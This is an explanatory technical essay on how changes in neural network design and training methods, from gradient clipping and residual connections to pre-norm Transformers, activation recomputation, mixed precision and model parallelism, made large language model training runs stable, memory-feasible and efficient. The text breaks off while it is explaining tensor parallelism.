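# How Changes to Model Design Have Removed Limits on Large AI Training Runs

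## What stops a training run from using more compute

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it by running trillions of words through it and adjusting its internal numbers after every batch to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models have grown by a factor of about 4.1 per year. Developers get the extra compute by buying more accelerators, the chips (GPUs or Google's TPUs) that do the arithmetic.

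Buying chips does not guarantee that a training run can use them. The numbers inside the network can grow until training collapses, the model can be too big for the chips' memory, or the chips can spend most of their time waiting for data. Since the early 1990s, researchers have eased these limits by changing network designs, training algorithms and number formats. Patel and Han (2026) claim in *pretraining progress is mostly data* that the main value of work on models has been "making larger amounts of compute usable in the first place". Their claim concerns pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text.

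### One training step

Nearly all large language models are Transformers, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A Transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Beam, an open-weight model described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), has 52 layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each vector separately. Both blocks mostly multiply vectors by large tables of numbers, called parameters, which training changes. The vectors passing through the layers are called activations and differ for every text.

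Training repeats the same step many thousands of times:

1. In the forward pass, a batch of text goes through all the layers. At the end the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.
2. The loss measures how wrong the probabilities were. For each position it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a thousand costs 6.9.
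3. The backward pass works from the loss back to the first layer, using the chain rule of calculus. It yields the gradient: the direction and size of change in each parameter that would alter the loss fastest. The calculation needs the activations from the forward pass, so the hardware has to store them or compute them again.
4. The optimizer moves every parameter a little way against its gradient. The learning rate sets the length of the move. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses the second to even out the size of the moves.

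*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens needs about 6 × N × D FLOPs. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOPs. The backward pass takes about twice as many. Attention adds a term that grows with the length of the text, which Reflection AI put at about 2% of the total for Beam's pretraining.

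The parameter count N is ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model such as Beam. Beam's feed-forward blocks hold many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. The model stores 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for any one token. These active parameters determine how much arithmetic it needs, and the stored parameters determine how much memory.

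### What a cluster consists of

*How to Think About TPUs* describes a TPU as a core specialized in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory. At this level of detail, the description also fits a GPU. Each accelerator has a peak speed in FLOP/s, a memory capacity in bytes, and a memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which bytes move between the memory and the arithmetic units. A cluster also has an interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which accelerators exchange bytes.

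Accelerators can exchange data much faster within a rack than between racks. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes a cluster where an accelerator can send 900 GB/s to others in its own rack but only 50 GB/s to other racks. Reflection AI trained Beam on 6,144 accelerators, using 64 per rack, so the job covered 96 racks and any data sent between them went over the slower links.

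No single chip can train a model of this size, so engineers divide the work among many. They can give each chip a different part of the batch, a portion of the parameters, or a few of the experts. Splitting the parameters reduces the memory each chip needs but adds communication between chips. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many GPUs, treats computation, communication and memory as three quantities that engineers can often trade against one another.

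### Three ways to fail

**Divergence.** The backward pass multiplies the gradient by a factor at each layer. If each of 100 layers enlarges the gradient by 10%, it is about 14,000 times too large when it reaches the first layer. If each shrinks it by 10%, less than 0.003% of it is left. An exploding gradient makes the optimizer move the parameters far from their previous values. The loss then jumps (a loss spike) and either comes back down or keeps rising until the values overflow the number format. Engineers can restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, but the problem may recur if the model's design caused it. Deeper networks multiply the gradient by more factors, and longer runs have more steps in which something can go wrong.

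This problem also occurs in small runs. Patel and Han saw gradient spikes when they trained a recipe modelled on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, although none of their runs used more than 10^19 FLOPs. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer at batch sizes above 128 with plain gradient descent, an optimizer simpler than Adam.

**Lack of memory.** Besides its parameters, a model in training needs memory for gradients, optimizer averages and activations. In Wojdyla's example, a model with 535 billion parameters takes almost 8 TiB before counting activations. One accelerator has 185 GiB, so the model needs at least 44 of them. If a run needs more memory than is available, the program stops with an out-of-memory error. Spreading the model over more accelerators solves this, but they then have to exchange data that each no longer stores itself, and they can sit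 idle while waiting for it.

**Idle chips.** Suppose an accelerator needs 100 milliseconds for its share of the arithmetic in a training step, and must receive 10 GB from other chips in the same step. Inside a rack, at 900 GB/s, the transfer takes 11 milliseconds and adds no time to the step if the software overlaps it with the arithmetic. Between racks, at 50 GB/s, the transfer takes 200 milliseconds, so even with overlap the chip is idle for half the step. A chip twice as fast would not shorten the step. Engineers call such a run communication-bound.

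Moving data can also limit how much computation a single chip does. Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues (2025), in *How to Scale Your Model*, warn that an accelerator rated at 500 trillion operations per second can easily do only a tenth of that if it is busy moving parameters within its own memory. They add that promising architectures routinely fail because they cannot run efficiently at scale, or because nobody does the work to make them efficient.

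Some causes are ordinary engineering details. Reflection AI found that a routine for rescaling activations took up so much of each chip that data transfers could not run at the same time. A different implementation cut the time per step by 10%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that assigning machines at random on a 512-GPU cluster can cause network congestion that slows a job two- to threefold.

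### Utilization

Idleness has a standard measure. Utilization, often written MFU for "model FLOPs utilization", is the share of a cluster's peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic:

utilization = (6 × N × D) / (number of accelerators × peak FLOP/s of each × seconds of training)

A cluster of 10,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, has a total peak of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At 50% utilization it delivers 10^19 FLOP/s and finishes a training run of 10^25 FLOPs in a million seconds, or about 12 days. At 20% utilization, the same run on the same cluster takes about 29 days, and the developer pays for two and a half times as many chip-hours.

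Beam's pretraining ran far below the hardware's peak speed. Training its 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. At a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s each, the 6,144 accelerators could have done this in 2.8 days, but pretraining took 21.9 days. Utilization was 21% when the run was going smoothly and 18% on average, because speed recovered slowly after each restart. Only 77% of the elapsed time went to steps that contributed to the final model, a share engineers call goodput. The rest went to 103 recoveries, redoing lost steps, and 1.7 days in which the cluster did other work. Dividing 2.8 days by 0.18 and then by 0.77 gives about 20 days, close to the actual 21.9.

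Comparisons between published figures for model FLOPs utilization (MFU) need caution. MFU does not count arithmetic that a run repeats to save memory. It also depends on which peak throughput is used as the denominator, since accelerators run faster on shorter number formats. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides the throughput of training in a 4-bit format by the peak for a 16-bit one, and notes that the result can exceed 100%. MFU also differs from the "GPU utilization" that monitoring software displays. According to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026), GPU utilization can stay high while MFU drops when the chip is mostly moving data to and from memory.

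A design with lower utilization can still be the better choice, because developers want the lowest loss for their chip-hours. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests aiming for utilization above 40%, yet Beam reached 21% and Wojdyla reports 21.5% for a mixture-of-experts model with a similar number of active parameters. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) used calculations to search for the best mixture-of-experts model that 256 accelerators could train in 20 days. The candidate that performed the most useful arithmetic, 1.94 × 10^23 FLOPs, had a worse predicted loss than one that performed 1.23 × 10^23.

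### What a change to the model can do

Researchers usually compare training methods by compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one. If the old method needs three times as much compute to reach the same loss, the gain is 3. Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C.

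Some changes give the same gain at every size of training run. A method with a gain of 2 at 10^15 FLOPs still has a gain of 2 at 10^25, so one small experiment is enough to measure the gain.

Other changes are scale-dependent, meaning that their gain varies with the amount of compute; the ones that matter here gain more as runs grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives the hypothetical case of a gain of 2 at 10^15 FLOPs and 1,000 at 10^25. Such growth follows naturally from the way loss falls with compute. Suppose the old method's loss, above some floor that no model can beat, is a × C^(−α), and the new method's is b × C^(−β). Setting the two equal gives

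f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

When the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. When β is a quarter larger than α, the gain grows as C^0.2, so a budget 100 times larger multiplies it by 2.5. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available compute.

A change can also let a run finish, or keep its chips busy, at a size where it otherwise could not. Counting FLOPs alone misses this benefit. If the old method diverges or runs out of memory at 10^25 FLOPs, the gain is undefined, because no amount of extra compute would let the old method complete the run. If the old method works but leaves chips idle, both methods use the same number of FLOPs to reach the same loss, so the gain is exactly 1, however many weeks the new method saves. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge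 this gap. Some of the changes they tested made training more stable but barely more efficient, and FlashAttention, a faster way of computing the same attention, saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (Byrnes, 2026) gives the example of a company that has 60% utilization and buys more chips. The larger cluster creates new communication problems, utilization drops to 40%, and engineers bring it back to 60%. An outsider would see more compute and no better algorithms, although without the engineers' work the enlarged cluster would have lost a third of its useful output. Byrnes would count this work as part of the increase in compute, since counting it as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain in addition to the new chips would count it twice. That is sensible, but it means that a low measured rate of algorithmic progress is not evidence that such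 work was unimportant.

The boundaries between these effects are blurred. An engineer can sometimes stabilize a run by lowering the learning rate, or fit a model into memory by recomputing activations instead of storing them. The old method then works but uses more compute or time, so the benefit of the new method is a finite saving. When a run is described as impossible without a new method, this often means that it would have taken several times more compute or time.

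Patel and Han's experiments measured compute-equivalent gains, which were 12.0 times for better data and 3.7 times for better models. Their claim that model changes also mattered because they removed limits on larger runs is an interpretation that their experiments could not have tested. Their largest runs used about 10^19 FLOPs, a millionth of the compute in the 10^25 FLOP example and far too little to strain the memory or network of a large cluster. A design that has no effect at 10^19 FLOPs but prevents a collapse at 10^25 would have shown no gain in their results.

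## Training deep networks at all, 1991–2020

Exploding and vanishing gradients held back neural networks long before anyone trained one on thousands of accelerators. Sepp Hochreiter analyzed both problems in his 1991 diploma thesis, and Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published a mathematical treatment in 1994. Both works dealt mainly with recurrent networks, then the usual design for text and other sequences. Over the next three decades researchers found a series of fixes, most of them a line or two of code.

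### The gradient as a product

Take a network in which layer i turns the vector x_(i−1) into x_i = σ(W_i x_(i−1)). W_i is the layer's parameter matrix, and σ is a simple curve, such as tanh, that acts on each element separately. The layer's Jacobian, J_i, is the matrix of derivatives of every output element with respect to every input element. Here it is W_i with each row multiplied by the slope of σ at that element. The chain rule then connects the gradient at an early layer k to the gradient at the last layer L, with E standing for the loss:

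∂E/∂x_k = ∂E/∂x_L × J_L × J_(L−1) × … × J_(k+1)

If every layer held a single number, the gradient would compound as described earlier. Over 100 layers, factors of 1.1 multiply to about 13,800 and factors of 0.9 to about 0.00003. Real Jacobians stretch vectors in some directions and shrink them in others, so a gradient can explode along one direction while vanishing along the rest.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a state vector from each token to the next:

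x_t = W σ(x_(t−1)) + W_in u_t + b

where u_t is the token at step t. Training it on a 100-token text amounts to training a 100-layer network in which every layer has the same matrix W. That makes the problem worse. In an ordinary network, a layer that enlarges the gradient can offset one that shrinks it, but a single matrix tends to push the same way at every step.

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, derived conditions for vanishing and exploding gradients. Let γ be the steepest slope of σ, which is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If W stretches every vector by a factor of less than 1/γ, each Jacobian shrinks the gradient, and the contribution of distant tokens decays exponentially. The gradient can explode only if W stretches some vector by a factor of more than 1/γ, and even then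 it may not.

An exploding gradient can ruin the parameters in one step. A vanishing gradient is harder to notice because training continues, but the network cannot learn that a word near the start of a text matters for a word near the end.

### Gates and clipping

In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber addressed the vanishing gradient with a recurrent design called long short-term memory (LSTM). Its memory units connect to themselves with a fixed weight of 1, so a gradient traveling back along that path is multiplied by exactly 1 at each step and does not shrink. Learned gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1, control what enters and leaves the memory. Pascanu and colleagues point out that this design does not explicitly address exploding gradients. Gradients also travel back through the gates and the rest of the network, where they can still grow because the factor is not fixed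 at 1.

Their own remedy for explosion was gradient clipping. If g is the gradient over all parameters, ‖g‖ its length and τ a threshold, the rule is:

if ‖g‖ ≥ τ, replace g with (τ / ‖g‖) × g

Clipping a gradient's length at a threshold of 1 shrinks a gradient of length 50 fifty-fold and keeps its direction. Where gradients explode, the loss as a function of the parameters tends to have a steep wall, and an unclipped step there moves the parameters far away. A shorter step keeps them nearby, where the next gradient is useful again. Mikolov had earlier clipped each element of the gradient separately, which can change its direction, but the two methods performed about equally well in practice.

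Gradient clipping limits the harm that a large product of Jacobians can do, without changing the product itself. In a test of predicting the next character of English text, it lowered the training loss from 1.46 to 1.34 bits per character and the test loss from 1.50 to 1.42. Because both fell, Pascanu and colleagues concluded that clipping fixes an optimization problem rather than reducing overfitting.

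Clipping cannot restore a gradient that has vanished. On an artificial task that required remembering the order of two symbols, gradient descent failed on sequences longer than 20 steps with or without clipping. With an extra penalty on gradients that change size as they pass back through the sequence, it succeeded on sequences of up to 200 steps. The lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) explain that vanishing gradients are a harder problem than exploding ones because a gradient near zero may mean either that two words are unrelated or that the network's parameters are badly set, and there is no direct way to tell which.

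### Starting weights and normalization

When each layer has its own matrix, engineers can choose the random starting weights so that the factors begin close to 1. Suppose a layer has n inputs of variance 1 and its weights have variance v. Each output is a sum of n products, so its variance is n × v, and the signal keeps its size if v = 1/n. The same argument for the backward pass gives one over the number of outputs. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio proposed a compromise in 2010, now known as Xavier initialization:

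v = 2 / (n_in + n_out)

This derivation assumes that σ is roughly a straight line. The rectifier (ReLU), which most image networks used by 2015, replaces negative values with zero and so discards half of the signal's power at every layer. Over 30 layers the signal's amplitude would shrink by a factor of 2^15, or about 33,000. Doubling the variance of the weights to 2/n compensates. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), a 30-layer network converged with this correction but not with Xavier initialization. Before that, networks with more than about eight convolutional layers, the kind that process images, often would not train if every layer's initial weights were drawn with the same fixed variance. One team worked around this by training an eight-layer network first and building the deeper ones from it.

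Initialization only controls the first step, because the weights then change. Normalization corrects the size of the signal throughout training. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, took each activation, subtracted its mean over the current batch and divided by its standard deviation. A learned scale and shift followed, so that the network could still represent whatever it could before. If BN is this operation, u the layer's input and a any positive number, then

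BN((aW)u) = BN(Wu)

Doubling the weights therefore changes neither the output nor the Jacobian, so large weights no longer inflate the product of Jacobians. It also halves the gradient with respect to the weights, so weights change more slowly as they grow.

Ioffe and Szegedy tested batch normalization on an image classifier that needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. Adding normalization alone cut this to 13.3 million steps. Normalization also let the network train at five times the original learning rate, a rate at which the unnormalized network's parameters overflowed. With the higher rate and other changes to the training recipe that normalization made possible, the network needed 2.1 million steps.

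Batch normalization makes the result for one example depend on the others in its batch, so it works badly when batches are small. It also needs separate statistics for each time step of a recurrent network. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, computed the mean μ and standard deviation s over the elements of a single example's vector x instead:

LN(x) = scale × (x − μ) / s + shift

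Layer normalization works with a batch of one. "Layer Normalization" (2016) noted that batch normalization did not suit very large distributed models, whose batches per machine have to be small. In a recurrent network, layer normalization also cancels the tendency of the state to grow or shrink a little at every step.

### Residual connections

Good initialization and normalization made it possible to train networks with tens of layers, but adding more layers could make them worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The 56-layer network had higher error even on the training images, so overfitting was not the cause. A deeper network should be able to match a shallower one if it has the same layers plus extra ones that pass their input through unchanged,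 but the optimizer did not find that solution.

Their fix was to make doing nothing easy. A residual connection adds a block's input x to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction F:

y = x + F(x)

If the best thing a block can do is nothing, the optimizer just has to push the weights in F towards zero. The addition costs no parameters and almost no arithmetic. He and colleagues compared networks with and without it on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of image:

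| Layers | Arithmetic per image (multiply-adds) | Error, plain | Error, residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.8 billion | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 3.6 billion | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Doubling the arithmetic by adding layers made the model slightly worse without residual connections and clearly better with them. At 18 layers, the two kinds of network had nearly equal final errors, although the residual network converged faster. A comparison at that depth alone would have given researchers little reason to adopt residual connections. This is an early example of an innovation whose benefit depends on scale, in this case depth.

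He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the reason deep plain networks trained poorly, although textbooks often present residual connections as a cure for vanishing gradients. Their plain networks already used batch normalization, and they checked that the gradients had healthy sizes. Training three times longer did not help. They guessed that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, but did not explain why.

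The following year, the same group analyzed what residual connections do to the gradient. In He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, the derivation starts from blocks that add their input with nothing else on the path, so x_(l+1) = x_l + F(x_l). Applying this repeatedly from block l up to block L gives

x_L = x_l + F(x_l) + F(x_(l+1)) + … + F(x_(L−1))

and differentiating gives

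∂E/∂x_l = ∂E/∂x_L × (1 + ∂/∂x_l [F(x_l) + … + F(x_(L−1))])

Because of the 1, the gradient at the last block reaches every earlier block directly, however many blocks lie between. The total would vanish only if the second term equaled −1 for nearly every example in a batch, which is unlikely. If the shortcut instead multiplies its input by a number λ, the 1 becomes λ^(L−l), and the exponential factor returns. In a 110-layer network with 54 blocks, a λ of 0.5 leaves 0.5^54 of the direct signal, or about 6 × 10^−17. That network failed to train properly. When F was also halved, it reached 12.35% error, compared with 6.61% for the unscaled shortcut. The best design passed the input along the shortcut unchanged and moved normalization and the rectifier to the start of each block, which lowered the error of a 1,001-layer network from 7.61% to 4.92%.

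The formula offers less protection against explosion. Each later F depends on the earlier ones, so the bracket equals a product of factors (1 + F′), where F′ is the derivative of one block's F. If every F′ were 0.1, the product over 100 blocks would again be 13,800. Residual networks avoid this because each block's contribution is small, and He and colleagues had found that it gets smaller as networks get deeper. Some developers have since replaced the single shortcut with hyper-connections, which are several shortcuts that the model learns to mix.

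### From recurrence to attention

None of these methods changed the order in which a recurrent network computes its states. Each state depends on the one before, so the hardware must compute them one after another, as the tutorial *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. A 1,000-token text needs 1,000 consecutive steps, and neither a larger cluster nor a faster interconnect can reduce that number. A developer can process more texts side by side, but *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) noted that memory limits how many long texts fit in a batch.

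Their Transformer dropped recurrence and kept attention, which researchers had until then mostly used as an addition to recurrent networks. Each token's vector yields a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much weight the second token's value gets in the first token's output. Stacking the queries, keys and values into matrices Q, K and V gives

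Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the length of a key. No output depends on any other output of the same layer, so a few large matrix multiplications produce all of them at once, and accelerators are very good at those. During training the whole text is available from the start, so the model can predict every next token in one pass. A mask gives later tokens zero weight, so that the model cannot look ahead at the answer. The layers still have to run in order, but the number of consecutive steps now depends on depth and no longer on the length of the text. The gain is for training: a Transformer that writes text still produces one token at a time.

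Dividing by √d_k also helps prevent vanishing gradients. The dot product of two random vectors with 64 elements of variance 1 has a variance of 64, so scores of 8 or −8 are common. Scores that far apart make the softmax put almost all its weight on one token, which leaves its gradient close to zero. Dividing by √64 brings the typical score back to 1.

Attention also shortens the product of Jacobians between distant tokens. In a recurrent network, the gradient passes through one Jacobian for every token in between, whereas any two tokens in a Transformer are one attention step apart.

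Attention layers need more arithmetic than recurrent layers on long texts. For n tokens and vectors of length d, a recurrent layer needs on the order of n × d² operations and an attention layer n² × d. With d = 512, an attention layer needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a 50-token sentence and about ten times as many for a 5,000-token document.

Vaswani and colleagues tested the Transformer on translation, scoring it by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. Their large model scored 28.4 from English to German after 3.5 days on eight GPUs. Google's earlier recurrent system had scored 24.6 with the same estimated training compute, 2.3 × 10^19 FLOPs. The small Transformer scored 27.3 with a seventh of that. These compute estimates multiply training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed per GPU (for the large model,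 3.5 days × 8 GPUs × 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s). They therefore reflect chip time more than the number of operations performed, and we cannot tell from them how much of the advantage came from busier chips and how much from better learning per FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues later compared the two designs at matched compute.

### Normalization before each sub-layer

The original Transformer normalized after each residual addition, an arrangement now called post-norm. The alternative, pre-norm, normalizes the input of each sub-layer (the attention or feed-forward block) and leaves the residual path alone:

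post-norm: x → LN(x + F(x))

pre-norm: x → x + F(LN(x))

A pre-norm model adds one more normalization after the last layer.

Post-norm Transformers needed learning-rate warmup, in which the learning rate rises linearly from near zero to its maximum over a set number of steps (4,000 in the original Transformer paper) before declining. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020), Xiong, Yang and colleagues trained a small post-norm model to translate German into English. It reached a BLEU score of about 34 with warmup and 8.45 without. The length of the warmup also mattered. With a 500-step warmup, doubling the maximum learning rate cut the score from 31.16 to 2.77.

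They traced this to the size of the gradient at the start of training. Layer normalization divides by the size of its input, so its Jacobian is smaller when the input is larger. In a pre-norm network nothing shrinks the residual path, and every layer adds to it, so the squared length of the vector grows in proportion to the number of layers L. The final normalization then scales the gradients down by about √L. In a post-norm network the vector returns to a standard size after every layer, and there is no such reduction. The upper bounds they proved for the gradient in the last feed-forward block, up to a constant, are:

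post-norm: d × √(ln d)

pre-norm: d × √(ln d / L)

Measurements on models with 6 to 14 layers in each half agreed. The post-norm gradient stayed at about 1.6 at every depth, while the pre-norm gradient fell as layers were added. Post-norm gradients were uneven, large near the output and smaller towards the input. The analysis of residual networks helps explain this, since post-norm puts a normalization on the shortcut in every layer and the backward pass must go through all of them. He and colleagues had seen similar harm in image networks, where normalizing after the addition raised the error from 6.61% to 8.17%.

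On this account, warmup keeps the steps short until the large gradients near the output have subsided. A rival explanation was that Adam's running averages are unreliable in the first steps because they are based on few samples. Xiong and colleagues found that warmup also helped plain gradient descent, which keeps no such averages, so they cannot be the only reason warmup helps. Their pre-norm models trained without warmup and learned faster, performing about as well after nine passes through the data as post-norm models did after fifteen. Nguyen and Salazar similarly reported in *Transformers without Tears* (2019) that post-norm models trained without warmup often failed with as few as five or six layers.

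*A Survey of Transformers* (2021) reports that post-norm usually gives a better model than pre-norm if training converges. Developers of large models accepted this drawback of pre-norm because a run that diverges produces no usable model. OpenAI had already moved normalization to the input of each block in GPT-2 (2019). It also divided the starting weights of GPT-2's residual layers by the square root of the number of those layers, so that the sum of their outputs did not grow with depth. Xiong and colleagues' theorem covers only the start of training in a simplified model, and does not cover runs that become unstable after weeks.

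### The same methods in 2026

Large language models in 2026 still use most of these methods. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest with 375 billion parameters. All six are Transformers with residual connections. The team clipped the gradient's length at 1.0 throughout pretraining and used warmup for the first 3,000 to 4,500 steps of each run. Warmup is a small part of a run of 1.1 million steps, and it is useful for reasons other than post-norm, including Adam's unreliable early averages and the very large batches of modern runs. Pre-norm is still usual in open models such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, although some newer models normalize each block's output before adding it to the residual path.

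Layer normalization is still used in a simpler form called RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean and divides each vector by the root mean square of its elements. In a vector of length d, a single normalized element can be as large as √d, or about 90 when d is 8,192, and the K2-Horizon team considers such outliers a source of instability. In four of the six models, the team split each vector into two or four groups and normalized each group separately. In the 32-billion-parameter model, splitting vectors of length 5,120 into four groups lowered the maximum from about 72 to 36. The team reports that the grouping made training substantially more stable.

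LSTMs and batch normalization have almost disappeared from large language models, but gates are still in use. One K2-Horizon model multiplies the output of its attention blocks by a learned gate that starts at about 1, so each block begins as ordinary attention. Even with all these methods, the 375-billion-parameter model had loss spikes during pretraining, and the team had to roll the run back to earlier checkpoints.

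## Fitting the model in memory, 2016–2022

Once deep Transformers trained reliably, the models quickly became too large to fit in one chip's memory. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. Over the same period, the memory of Nvidia's leading GPU rose from 32 GB to 80 GB. Engineers fit the larger models in memory with a handful of methods, most of which they still use.

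### Where the bytes go

Training needs far more memory than the parameters themselves. With the Adam optimizer and the usual mix of 16-bit and 32-bit number formats, each parameter takes 16 bytes:

| Stored for each parameter | Format | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter, for the forward and backward pass | BF16 | 2 |
| Gradient | BF16 | 2 |
| Precise "master" copy of the parameter | FP32 | 4 |
| Adam's two running averages | FP32 | 8 |

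GPT-2's parameters take up only 3 GB in a 16-bit format, but training it takes at least 24 GB before any activations are stored. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) reported that GPT-2 did not fit on a 32 GB GPU during training. On the same basis, GPT-3 needs 2.8 TB, which would fill 88 of those GPUs or 35 GPUs with 80 GB each.

Activations come on top. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, worked out how many bytes a Transformer layer has to keep for the backward pass:

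bytes per layer = s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s / h)

Here s is the number of tokens in each text, b the number of texts, h the length of each token's vector, and a the number of attention heads, which run the attention calculation side by side on shorter vectors. The second term in the brackets comes from the attention weights. Each head stores one weight for every pair of tokens, so the memory for these weights grows with the square of the text length. For GPT-3 (h = 12,288, a = 96, s = 2,048), the brackets come to 34 + 80, and one text needs 2.9 GB per layer, or 275 GB for all 96 layers.

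Some free memory is also unusable because it is split into pieces that are too small. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw runs stop with an out-of-memory error while more than 30% of the memory was free.

### Recomputing activations

A program can discard activations and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. The idea came from older work on automatic differentiation, and Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, turned it into a general method for neural networks, now called gradient checkpointing or activation recomputation:

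1. Divide the layers into segments. During the forward pass, keep only the output of each segment.
2. In the backward pass, start with the last segment. Run its layers forward again from the saved input, this time storing their activations.
3. Compute the segment's gradients, free the memory, and move to the segment before it.

When n layers form k segments, the program stores the k segment outputs plus the activations of the n/k layers in one segment. The sum k + n/k is smallest when k = √n, which gives 2√n. A 100-layer network then stores about 20 layers' worth of activations instead of 100.

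Gradient checkpointing adds one extra forward pass to each training step. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so the step should take about a third longer. Chen and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 30%, and cut the memory for a 1,000-layer image network from 48 GB to 7 GB. Applying the method again inside each segment of an n-layer network reduces memory further, to about log₂ n layers' worth, but increases the forward computation by a factor of about log₂ n.

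In Transformers, engineers usually save only the input of every layer and recompute the other activations. That cuts GPT-3's activations from 275 GB per text to 4.8 GB. Korthikanti and colleagues at Nvidia found that this recomputation made their training runs 30–40% slower. The attention weights account for most of the memory but little of the arithmetic, so recomputing only that part saves 70% of GPT-3's activation memory and adds 2.7% to its FLOPs. They also divided the remaining activations more evenly among the GPUs. Together, these changes raised throughput by about 30% over full recomputation, on models from 22 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

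### Shorter number formats

FP32, the standard format until about 2017, stores a number in 32 bits. FP16 uses half the space, and GPUs of the time could do FP16 arithmetic two to eight times faster. But FP16 is less precise, and it rounds anything much smaller than 2^−24 (about 6 × 10^−8) to zero. Either problem can ruin training. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) showed how to work around both.

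FP16 rounding can make small updates disappear. Near 1, neighboring FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 gives 1, and a thousand such additions still give 1. Keeping a master copy of the weights in FP32 solves this. The optimizer adds its updates to the master copy, and the program rounds that copy to FP16 for the next forward and backward pass. A Mandarin speech model trained by updating its FP16 weights directly lost 80% in relative accuracy, while one trained with a master copy matched FP32 training.

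Tiny gradients become zero before they reach the optimizer. Loss scaling prevents this by multiplying the loss by a constant before the backward pass. By the chain rule, this multiplies every gradient by the same constant, which the program divides out before the update. An object detector that diverged without scaling reached 77.1% precision with a constant of 8, compared with 76.9% for FP32. If the constant is too large, gradients overflow, so the program skips the update when it finds an infinity. Modern software adjusts the constant automatically, raising it after steps without overflow and lowering it after an overflow (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

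Like FP16, BF16 has 16 bits, but it uses more of them for the exponent, so it covers the same range as FP32 and makes loss scaling unnecessary. However, it is even less precise than FP16, with steps of about 0.008 near 1, so training still needs the master copy.

Narang and colleagues found that mixed precision roughly halved total memory, because activations took up most of it in their networks. Mixed precision with Adam still takes 16 bytes per parameter, the same as training entirely in FP32 (4 for the parameter, 4 for the gradient and 8 for the averages), because the master copy takes up the memory that the shorter formats save. For large language models, the gains are faster arithmetic, smaller activations and less data to move. Developers have since adopted 8-bit formats such as FP8.

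### Splitting the model across accelerators

Data parallelism is the simplest way to use many accelerators. Each one holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch, and the accelerators average their gradients after the backward pass. This doesn't reduce the memory each accelerator needs, since each must still store all 16 bytes per parameter. In 2019, models with more than about 1.4 billion parameters did not fit in an accelerator's memory.

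**Tensor parallelism** splits the matrices inside each layer. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, found a way to do this with little communication. A feed-forward block computes GeLU(XA)B, where X contains the token vectors, A and B are parameter matrices, and GeLU is a smooth variant of the rectifier. With two GPUs, the first takes half of the columns of A and the matching half of the rows of B, and the second takes the rest:

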